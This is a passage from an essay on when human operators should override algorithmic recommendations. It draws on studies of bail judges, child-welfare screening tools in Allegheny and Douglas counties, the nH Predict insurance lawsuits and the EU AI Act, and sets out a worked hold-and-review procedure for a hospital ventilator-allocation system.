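The misconduct rates among released and jailed defendants help explain the result for random release. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom 132 committed misconduct. If the judges had released all 1,000, an estimated 147 would have committed misconduct. That means only about 15 of the 170 people in jail would have done so, a rate of 9%, compared with 16% among those released. The estimate is imprecise enough that the jailed group could have been the riskier one, but the judges were clearly not good at identifying the riskier defendants.

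Similar results are common outside the courts. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people assisted by algorithms on the same task. The assisted people did best in only 16 of the articles.

### What set the better judges apart

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the better judges were not just lucky. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges did, and had similar politics and years of experience. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

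The better and weaker judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's habits from that information and found that the two groups would have done about equally well if they had followed those habits. The better judges did better than the model predicted and the weaker judges did worse, which suggests that the difference came from information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic facts, especially race.

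Some of this difference may come from the release conditions judges set rather than from better predictions. The better judges more often ordered drug treatment or supervision, while the weaker ones more often set money bail. If treatment prevents misconduct, a judge could beat the algorithm by helping the people she released, even if she was no better at choosing them.

The weaker judges also reacted more to shocking events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. Usually a different judge had released the defendant on bail. The better judges' release rate hardly changed, though with so few judges the difference between the groups could be chance. Across all the judges, the extra detentions fell mainly on defendants the algorithm rated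 as low-risk, and on non-white defendants far more than white ones. These detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct.

An operator's revulsion could carry over from one case to another in the same way. If the ventilator doctor watched a patient die last week after a similar transfer, disconnecting A may seem worse today, although nothing about A or B has changed. The doctor can ask whether the transfer would have seemed as abhorrent a month ago.

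### A software fault in Allegheny County

Overrides look better in studies from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. Its first version estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again, or that the child would enter foster care, within two years. The highest foster care scores triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval.

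For more than a year, a software fault made the tool treat some information in the families' records as missing, so some of its scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff investigated 66% of all cases that the tool flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

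Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After these investigations, the agency offered services to more than half of the families with underestimated scores, but to only 15% of the others. The additional investigations seem to have reached families who needed help.

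These overrides resemble Meehl's broken leg, because the staff knew something the tool didn't. They could look up the correct records in another system, and they had heard the call. But they may not have noticed any error in the score. Someone who read the records and ignored the score would have made the same corrections. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) confirmed that staff compensated for scores that were too low, even after allowing for other differences between cases. It found no evidence that experienced staff did this better, but the decisions of newer staff, who had never done the job without the tool, followed its scores more closely.

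The hotline results don't contradict the bail study. Catching a faulty score is easier than beating a working algorithm, so someone who is good at catching faulty scores could still make worse decisions than the algorithm. The hotline staff also had more information. They typically spent about half an hour on a call and its report, whereas the bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

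### Racial gaps in investigations

The Allegheny staff's discretion may also have reduced racial disparities in investigations. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone, investigating every case with a score of 15 or more.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
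|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Most of the staff interviewed thought the tool overestimated the risk for families who had a lot of contact with public services, which Black families had more often. Some consciously allowed for racial bias in who gets reported, but others said they never considered race. In one case with a score of 20, a caseworker wanted to skip the investigation because the child was already in custody. The score might have been accurate, but investigating the home would have achieved nothing.

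Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant to use the tool without staff. They compared cases before and after the tool was introduced, and concluded that the tool itself had narrowed the racial gap. Among families with the same risk score, the gap in investigation rates fell by 2.7 percentage points, or nearly half. Two of the three researchers had helped to build the tool. Their finding is compatible with the estimate for the tool alone, since staff and tool together may produce a smaller gap than either would alone. Cheng and Chouldechova complicate both accounts. In their analysis, the racial gap that remained among families with the same score was explained by other features of the cases, including the software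 fault, which affected Black and white families differently.

A smaller gap doesn't prove that decisions improved, because if children in one group were in more danger, equal investigation rates would leave some of them unprotected. Data on child injuries would be better evidence. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills gave child protection workers access to a risk score in randomly chosen cases. Access reduced hospital stays for child injuries and racial gaps in contact with the agency, apparently because it let workers concentrate on other details of the report. This is a good reason to give workers a score, but it doesn't show how often they should override it.

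### Explaining scores away in Douglas County

Researchers rarely hear what people say to each other when they override a score. In Douglas County, Colorado, the human services department filmed meetings where teams of caseworkers decided which reports to investigate. The county randomly chose some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. These teams discussed each report before looking at the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 reports in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

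When a score matched the team's view, the caseworkers accepted it and moved on. They ignored scores near the middle of the scale, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score differed from their view, they explained why it must be wrong. They thought the tool relied too heavily on a family's history or on factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed a decision, both times from closing the report to looking into it. Overall, the scores were not significantly associated with the teams' decisions.

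Many of the caseworkers' objections were accurate. The tool didn't use the current report, so its score couldn't reflect that a child had just been injured. But every score left out the current report, and Eiermann and colleagues saw nobody question a score that matched the team's opinion. The caseworkers were treating an ordinary limitation of the tool as a "broken leg", an exceptional fact that justifies an override, only when they disagreed with the score. The transcripts don't cover what later happened to the children, so the teams may still have been right more often than the tool.

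Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool. The caseworkers didn't say that scoring families was wrong or that the county was pursuing the wrong goal. But some of their remarks involved values. One team closed a report of suspected neglect despite a score of 19, and a caseworker pointed out that the boy had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces". She presented this as context the tool had missed, but it was also a judgment about how much a parent owes a child.

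### A bad forecast or a rejected objective

The bail study can measure judges' skill because the law there gives them a single objective, which is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Judges may consider other facts only if those facts affect the risk of misconduct. If a judge releases a defendant because she expects him to return to court and he disappears, her forecast was wrong.

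Suppose instead that a judge can release only one of two defendants. One is a mother with a 25% risk of misconduct, whose children will go into foster care if she is jailed. The other is a man with a 15% risk and no dependants. The judge accepts both forecasts and releases the mother. This choice makes the outcome 10 percentage points worse by the bail study's method. The judge can agree with that figure and still think she chose correctly, because the figure doesn't include the effect on the children.

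Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with other aims might do worse than the algorithm without being bad at prediction, though she would still be failing in her legal duty. To check for this, they repeated the analysis for violent crime alone, and for defendants grouped by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so the judges were probably not deliberately favouring one of these groups. This doesn't rule out a wish to spare parents, because the analysis didn't group defendants by whether they had children.

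A judge can't answer every criticism by saying that she rejects the objective, though. If she wants to spare parents, she should consistently release them more often than other people with the same risk. The weaker judges became harsher after a violent case, but the effect faded within a few shifts, which is hard to explain by any principle. Override data can therefore show that someone isn't following the principle they claim to follow, even though it can't show that the principle is wrong.

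The hotline staff's disagreement with their tool lies in between. The tool would have been right 51% of the time and the staff were right 46.5% of the time, measured by the outcomes the tool was predicting. But the staff were trying to judge whether a child was safe now, and asked, for example, whether there was food in the fridge. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues warn that such comparisons may score the staff on "a game that they are not playing". The staff and the tool are both meant to protect children, so the dispute is largely about which measurements best indicate harm. Researchers could help settle it by checking which ones predict injuries.

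A study like the one of bail judges couldn't settle the ventilator case. If the doctor keeps A connected because A's chances seem better than the software estimates, the study could show that the doctor is wrong. But if the doctor thinks it is wrong to take a ventilator from a patient who is using it, the study would record an expected loss of 9.6 life-years for each refusal, and the doctor could accept that estimate without changing their mind. Angelova and colleagues say their method doesn't suit sentencing, because the law lets judges pursue several aims at once. Ventilator allocation is more like sentencing than bail, since people disagree about what it should achieve.

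### What would show that a moral override was right?

A later change in an institution's rule may be a sign that an earlier override was right. In 2018 the designers of the Allegheny tool stopped using it to predict repeat reports, partly because of problems with that measure. If a caseworker had already been overriding high scores because she thought many repeat reports came from feuding ex-partners, the change would give her some support, especially if the designers had made it for the same reason. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a ban on taking ventilators from patients, but this would not show that it agreed with a doctor who had broken the ban, because the court ruled on a question of federal powers.

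Counting reversals can mislead, because people remember the objectors who turned out to be right and forget the ones who were wrong. An official who objected to every rule would have been right about each one that was later repealed. A fair count would start with all the objections made at the time and check how many the institution later accepted. Even then, institutions sometimes replace a good rule with a bad one, so how strongly a reversal supports an objection depends on the reasons for the reversal.

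Another sign is agreement among people who know the facts, have heard the best arguments on both sides and have nothing to gain. How they reached agreement matters. The Douglas County teams decided by consensus, but they looked for flaws only in the scores that contradicted them. A panel that examined the doctor's refusal that way would probably confirm whatever it believed at the start. Agreement would be more informative if ten people who approved of the refusal and ten who opposed it wrote down their opinions and argued, and 17 of them then approved. Even this could reflect one persuasive speaker, so a second panel should hear the case separately. If the panels stay evenly split, neither the doctor nor the hospital can claim that reflection supports their position.

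The people an override affects may also know about harms that nobody else saw. A parent can describe what an unnecessary investigation did to the family. But the decision can determine who is left to ask. Whether the doctor keeps A on the ventilator or moves it to B, the patient who gets it may live to say the doctor was right, and the other will be dead. The bail researchers faced a similar problem, because they could observe only the defendants whom the judges had released.

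A hospital can partly solve this by asking people beforehand, when they don't know whether they will ever be in A's position or B's. Their answers would show which risks they would accept for a rule they think is fair, although healthy people may misjudge what either position would be like. After the decision, the most informative opinions come from the people who lost out. B's family would have strong reason to condemn the doctor for leaving A connected. If they heard the doctor's reasons and still thought the refusal was right, their agreement would be better evidence than A's gratitude.

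## What should an override procedure look like?

An institution can give its staff the right to override a system and still make them afraid to do so. Patients in two American lawsuits allege that health insurers did this to the employees who oversee how long elderly people stay in nursing facilities.

### The nH Predict lawsuits

Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits through private insurers, which may pay for a nursing facility after a patient leaves hospital. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages these stays using software called nH Predict. The software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients, and estimates how long the patient will need to stay.

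In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), UnitedHealth patients and their families allege that the company set targets for keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that it disciplined and fired employees who deviated from the predictions, even when a patient needed more care. Humana's patients make the same allegations against Humana in the *Class Action Complaint* (2023). InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* traces the 1% target to internal UnitedHealth documents described by the health news outlet STAT.

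The software only forecasts how long a patient will stay. The alleged target would turn that forecast into an objective, because employees would score best by ending each stay on the predicted day. If the target applied to each stay, the 1% margin on a predicted 20 days would be less than five hours. If it applied to an average, an employee with 50 patients predicted to stay 17 days each would have 8.5 extra days in total, and one patient who needed ten more days would exceed that.

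JoAnne Barrows, one of the Humana patients, broke her leg in 2021 at 86. According to the complaint, she was not supposed to put weight on it for six weeks, but Humana ended her coverage after about two weeks. Her family appealed and lost. If the allegations are true, an employee who found this abhorrent and extended her stay would have risked being fired.

Both companies deny the allegations. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) rejects the claims about targets and discipline outright. According to the company's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, can approve a longer stay but can't deny one. A coordinator who can't tell whether a stay is still necessary refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, who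 apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The memorandum says coordinators use the forecast to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review each stay. Humana's *Defendant’s Answer and Affirmative Defenses to Plaintiffs’ First Amended Complaint* (2025) likewise states that doctors make every denial individually.

The patients' main allegation could be true even if doctors make every denial. Coordinators who feared discipline for approving long stays would refer more cases to the doctors, and denials could rise without any doctor looking at a forecast. Personnel records would help show whether this happened. UnitedHealth argued that searching them would be intrusive and burdensome, but the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order* (2026), ordered the company to hand over documents on how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical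 directors since November 2017. The court put off deciding whether nH Predict determined coverage. It also cited a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Since the company adopted naviHealth's reviewers and its software together, the increase doesn't show how much the software contributed.

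The patients also allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Wendell Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that this is the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be applied to all denials. Potter reports that across private Medicare plans in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of the refusals to approve care in advance and won more than 80% of those appeals. About 10% of the refusals would have been wrong if every patient who didn't appeal had been rightly refused, and about 98% if all of those patients had been wrongly refused.

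Neither court has decided whether the allegations are true. In Minnesota, the remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to request class certification and set a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. Those dates may change, because on September 1 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended the patients' deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose other changes. MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI* (2025) reports that a Kentucky judge let the case against Humana proceed. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) set deadlines of October 15, 2026 for requesting class certification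 and January 13, 2027 for Humana's response.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse a recommendation, and halt the system in a safe state. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

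The EU has postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes the emergency triage of patients. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, it has postponed them from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The ventilator software would probably fall into one of these groups if it had learned its survival forecasts from data, but a committee's paper scoring sheet would not. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't cover targeting software.

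Article 14 works best when stopping the system is safe. If a doctor switches off the ventilator software, the hospital must still choose which of the two men gets the ventilator. The Act also doesn't say what an employer may do to staff who override too often. A hospital that fired doctors for missing a 1% target could hardly claim to have given them authority and support, but a court would have to infer that from the Act's general wording.

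### Can operators do what the rules expect?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that they assume abilities people mostly lack. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations of its output don't reliably help. Green thinks these policies can do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because somebody is supposedly watching it.

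The research on overrides mostly supports Green. The doctors looking for early cancer were right in only a quarter of their overrides, and most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm. But the hotline staff in Allegheny County compensated for many faulty scores, because they had records and phone calls that the tool didn't use. Green's criticism is therefore strongest when an institution gives operators nothing to check a recommendation against.

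Before an institution uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that people can oversee it as planned, and the public would then review the evidence. A hospital could start with drills like those in airport security, where software inserts false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. The hospital could mix faulty recommendations into a simulation, including a few that nearly everyone would find wrong, such as taking a patient's ventilator because a donor's relative wants it. If half the doctors approved that transfer, the hospital couldn't rely on their oversight.

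*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that human operators can take the blame for failures they had little control over. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Its software hadn't recognized her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was partly at fault, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert for hours when she usually had nothing to do.

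A right to override can make this problem worse. If the doctor disconnects A and the public is outraged, the hospital can say that the doctor was free to refuse. A fair procedure would record who chose the objective and how much time the operator had. It would hold operators responsible for making the required checks and the people who chose the objective responsible for what it left out.

### Who should hold a veto?

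One way to protect operators is to let any of them stop an act they find abhorrent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain the danger of giving individuals this kind of power in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV, and each of them could publish the details alone. Even if they are all careful and well-meaning, the details will come out if just one of them overestimates the benefits of publishing. The larger the group, the more likely this is. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*, and it also applies when any member of a group can stop an act, since a good act will be blocked if just one member misjudges it.

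Suppose ten people on a ward can each veto a transfer, and each wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that nobody objects to a sound transfer is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the vetoes would block about 40% of sound transfers.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgment suggests. They could discuss the matter and decide together, follow a majority vote, or take into account that others with the same information have chosen differently. This advice is good when the group members' errors are independent, but worse for a dissenter whose colleagues all share a prejudice or an interest, because their agreement is weak evidence.

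The opposite arrangement lets operators refuse only for themselves, so a refused task passes to the next person. Suppose each of five operators would refuse a wrong act 80% of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so somebody carries out the act 67% of the time. A manager who knows which operators are willing could get it done sooner.

The table compares four rules for a group of five people who each object to 5% of sound acts and 80% of wrong ones. The last column assumes that 5% of recommendations are wrong. It counts 1 for each sound act blocked and 4 for each wrong act carried out.

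| Rule | Sound acts blocked | Wrong acts carried out | Harm per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection blocks the act | 23% | 0.03% | 215 |
| Two objections block it | 2.3% | 0.7% | 23 |
| Three objections block it | 0.1% | 5.8% | 13 |
| A refused task passes to the next person | almost none | 67% | 134 |

Requiring three objections works best here, though two would be best if carrying out a wrong act were 99 times as bad as blocking a sound one. The exact figures matter less than the poor results of letting one person veto an act or letting a person refuse but passing the task to someone else. Requiring several objections would help less if all five people had learned their reactions from the same teacher.

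Asking five people takes time, however. A hospital can avoid much of the unilateralist's curse by letting any one person hold a recommendation but requiring reviewers to agree before anyone blocks it. With ten staff, mistaken objections would still delay 40% of sound transfers. But suppose each delay reduces a transfer's benefit by about 7%, as in the ventilator case, and reviewers wrongly block one in ten of the sound transfers they see. The hospital would then lose about 7% of the total benefit of sound transfers, compared with 40% if any one person could block a transfer.

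### Forbidden acts, holds and reviews

A single operator's veto still makes sense for a short list of forbidden acts, such as killing a patient for his organs, which operators should refuse whatever the optimizer recommends. These acts are easy to recognize, so mistaken vetoes should be rare. If each of ten operators mistook a permitted act for a forbidden one only once in 1,000 times, their vetoes would block about 1% of permitted acts. Whoever maintains the list will be tempted to add to it whenever something upsets the staff. Each addition gives every operator another veto, so adding an act that divides informed people, like the ventilator transfer, requires a stronger justification than widespread dislike.

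For other acts, operators need the right to put a recommendation on hold. Toyota's factories use a similar system. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, a team leader comes to help, and the assembly line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area. Workers can raise the alarm before they are sure, and most alarms cause little disruption. In a hospital, holds take staff time and may harm the patient who waits. An operator could also obstruct a decision by holding it repeatedly, so the procedure should allow one hold per recommendation unless new facts emerge, and should end the hold before the delay rules out an option.

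Somebody then has to review the recommendation. To keep the second opinion independent, the reviewer should have treated neither patient and should judge the facts before learning what the software recommended or who objected. The reviewer also needs the authority to reject the recommendation and no financial stake in the decision. The main difficulty is staffing. A small hospital may have nobody suitable at three in the morning, and reviewers who trained with the operator may share the operator's reactions. The hospital could share a rota with one in another city and consult by telephone.

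Operators should record their reasons briefly. In an experiment reported by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 2000, people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Operators should also record whether they would still object if every figure were correct, so that the hospital can tell moral objections from doubts about the forecasts. But if only overrides require a written reason, following the software becomes the easier choice at the end of a long shift. The hospital can reduce this pressure by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the operator followed the recommendation. Operators may still write bland reasons if they fear that a lawyer will read them, and no form can entirely prevent that.

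### When time runs out

The procedure also needs a default for cases where nobody completes the review in time. If the default is to leave things as they are, an operator can block any recommendation by objecting and waiting. If the default is to carry out the recommendation, managers can defeat every objection by hiring too few reviewers. The hospital should therefore publish how often the default decides cases, and investigate if that rate rises.

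The hospital can decide whether an unreviewed objection should stop a transfer by default by looking at how often its doctors object. Suppose again that 5% of recommended transfers are mistaken and that an override is justified when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. If doctors object to more than 25% of transfers, fewer than 20% of their objections can be right, even if they catch every mistake, so an unreviewed objection should not stop the transfer. It should stop the transfer if they object to about 9% and are right in 34% of those cases, like the doctor with a likelihood ratio of 10.

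The 5% figure is a guess, and a doctor whose objections are unusually reliable would have to accept the same default as everyone else. But a default chosen in advance can't depend on whether the staff prefer A or B.

### Conscientious refusal and protection from reprisal

A doctor may lose the review and still be unwilling to disconnect A. *Conscientious refusal* lets people decline to take part in an act they believe is wrong without stopping others from doing it. Britain's Abortion Act of 1967 gives medical staff this right, except when the abortion is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Two Glasgow midwives argued that the right let them refuse to supervise colleagues who took part in abortions, but in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it covers only hands-on involvement. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, added that objectors generally have a duty to refer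 the case to a colleague who doesn't share the objection.

Some objectors think that finding a replacement makes them complicit, while the philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that doctors who won't provide legal and beneficial care because of their own values should choose another job. Conscientious refusal can also block care when many doctors refuse, or when even one refuses and no colleague is available. In Italy, roughly two-thirds of gynaecologists refuse to perform abortions, and some women have to travel to find one who will. The right to refuse should therefore depend on somebody else being ready to take over, and the hospital should ask in advance which senior staff will accept that duty.

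Handing the task to another operator spares the doctor but does little to protect A. A procedure can protect him better if the first refusal triggers a review. Suppose again that each operator refuses a wrong act 80% of the time, and that reviewers catch 90% of the wrong acts they see. The first operator would accept 20% of wrong acts and the reviewers would miss another 8%, so 28% would go ahead. If refused tasks just passed to the next operator in a line of five, 67% would go ahead.

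An override procedure won't work if people who object lose their jobs. In the survey of Romanian nurses, the link between moral distress and a wish to override was weaker among those who felt safe raising concerns. The Israeli intelligence officer who stopped the 2003 strike ended up at a desk job, which his colleagues would have noticed. Some laws offer protection. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that a federal court in Kentucky refused to dismiss the claims of a unit manager whose employer fired her for truthfully reporting patient safety violations on a company questionnaire. The court held that the state's healthcare whistleblower law protects people who answer questions as well as those who volunteer a report.

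Protecting operators who place holds will also protect some who object out of prejudice or to avoid unpleasant work. Somebody outside the ward should therefore look for patterns in the holds, though managers should never punish an operator for a single one made in good faith. A doctor who holds transfers only when the incoming patient is homeless, for example, needs investigating. Managers shouldn't judge performance by the total number of holds, since that would recreate the pressure alleged in the nH Predict lawsuits.

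### Audits that correct the objective

A review settles only one case, and the software will keep making the same kind of recommendation. Auditors should therefore group the recorded objections by reason and pass them to whoever is responsible for the software's objective. They should also check a random sample of recommendations that nobody questioned, because some faults, like the racial bias in the American health software, show up only across many cases.

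Audits are also risky, because an objective revised to end doctors' complaints could gradually stop counting people the doctors never meet. Before changing the objective, its owners should calculate who would have lived and died under the new version in past cases. They should make changes only between cases and tell operators about them, so that nobody counts the same harm twice.

### The ventilator case from start to finish

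Suppose the hospital adopts all of this before the epidemic. Its board consults staff and patients and signs a statement that the software will maximize expected life-years and give no weight to the act of withdrawing a ventilator. The law permits transferring a ventilator from one patient to another, so the board leaves such transfers off the list of forbidden acts. The board considers wrongly taking a ventilator from a patient four times as bad as wrongly leaving him on it. In drills, doctors object to about 9% of recommended transfers, and the board judges about a third of those objections correct. It therefore decides that if an objection goes unreviewed, the patient stays on the ventilator. Three reviewers are on call at all times, one of them from another hospital.

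At 2:00, the software recommends moving the ventilator from patient A to patient B. The doctor finds this abhorrent and spends three minutes confirming that A's test results are complete, B hasn't refused ventilation, and no nearby hospital has a free machine. The doctor would still object even if every figure were correct. At 2:03 the doctor calls a hold, a nurse starts ventilating B by hand, and the doctor writes: "A will probably live if we leave him on the ventilator, and moving it would take that chance from him."

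The reviewers see both men's medical details but not their names, the software's recommendation or the doctor's note. They can't infer that somebody has objected, because the hospital also sends them cases that nobody questioned. Each writes down an answer before they discuss the case. By 2:20, two favour giving the ventilator to B and one favours leaving it with A, so the transfer can go ahead. If the panel is right 90% of the time, its decision lowers the chance that the recommendation is mistaken from 34% to about 6%, well below the 20% threshold. If B's chance of survival fell steadily during the 17-minute hold, he lost about two percentage points, or 0.4 expected life-years.

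The doctor still refuses to disconnect A. A senior colleague who agreed to this duty beforehand takes over, reads the doctor's note and learns what A needs to be comfortable. The colleague tells A's family what is about to happen, who made the rule and why the reviewers upheld it, then sedates A and moves the ventilator. Nobody asks the doctor to defend the refusal, but the doctor must stay until the handover is complete.

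If two reviewers had sided with A, the doctor would have kept him connected, and the staff would have owed B's family the same explanation. If no panel decision had arrived by 2:33, when B could wait no longer, A would also have kept the ventilator by default, and the hospital would have had to explain why its reviewers were late.

A month later, the auditors find that the software recommended 60 transfers and doctors objected to 12. In 8 of those 12, the transfer would have gained less than 2 life-years, and the reviewers blocked 7 of the 8. The auditors send the reviewers a sample of small-gain transfers that nobody questioned, and the reviewers reject most of those too. The board considers a penalty of 2 life-years for taking a ventilator from a patient who is using it, checks which past patients would have lived or died under it, and then adds it to the software. The penalty wouldn't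 have saved A, because moving his ventilator gained 9.6 life-years, but doctors no longer have to object every time the software would disconnect somebody to gain a few months.
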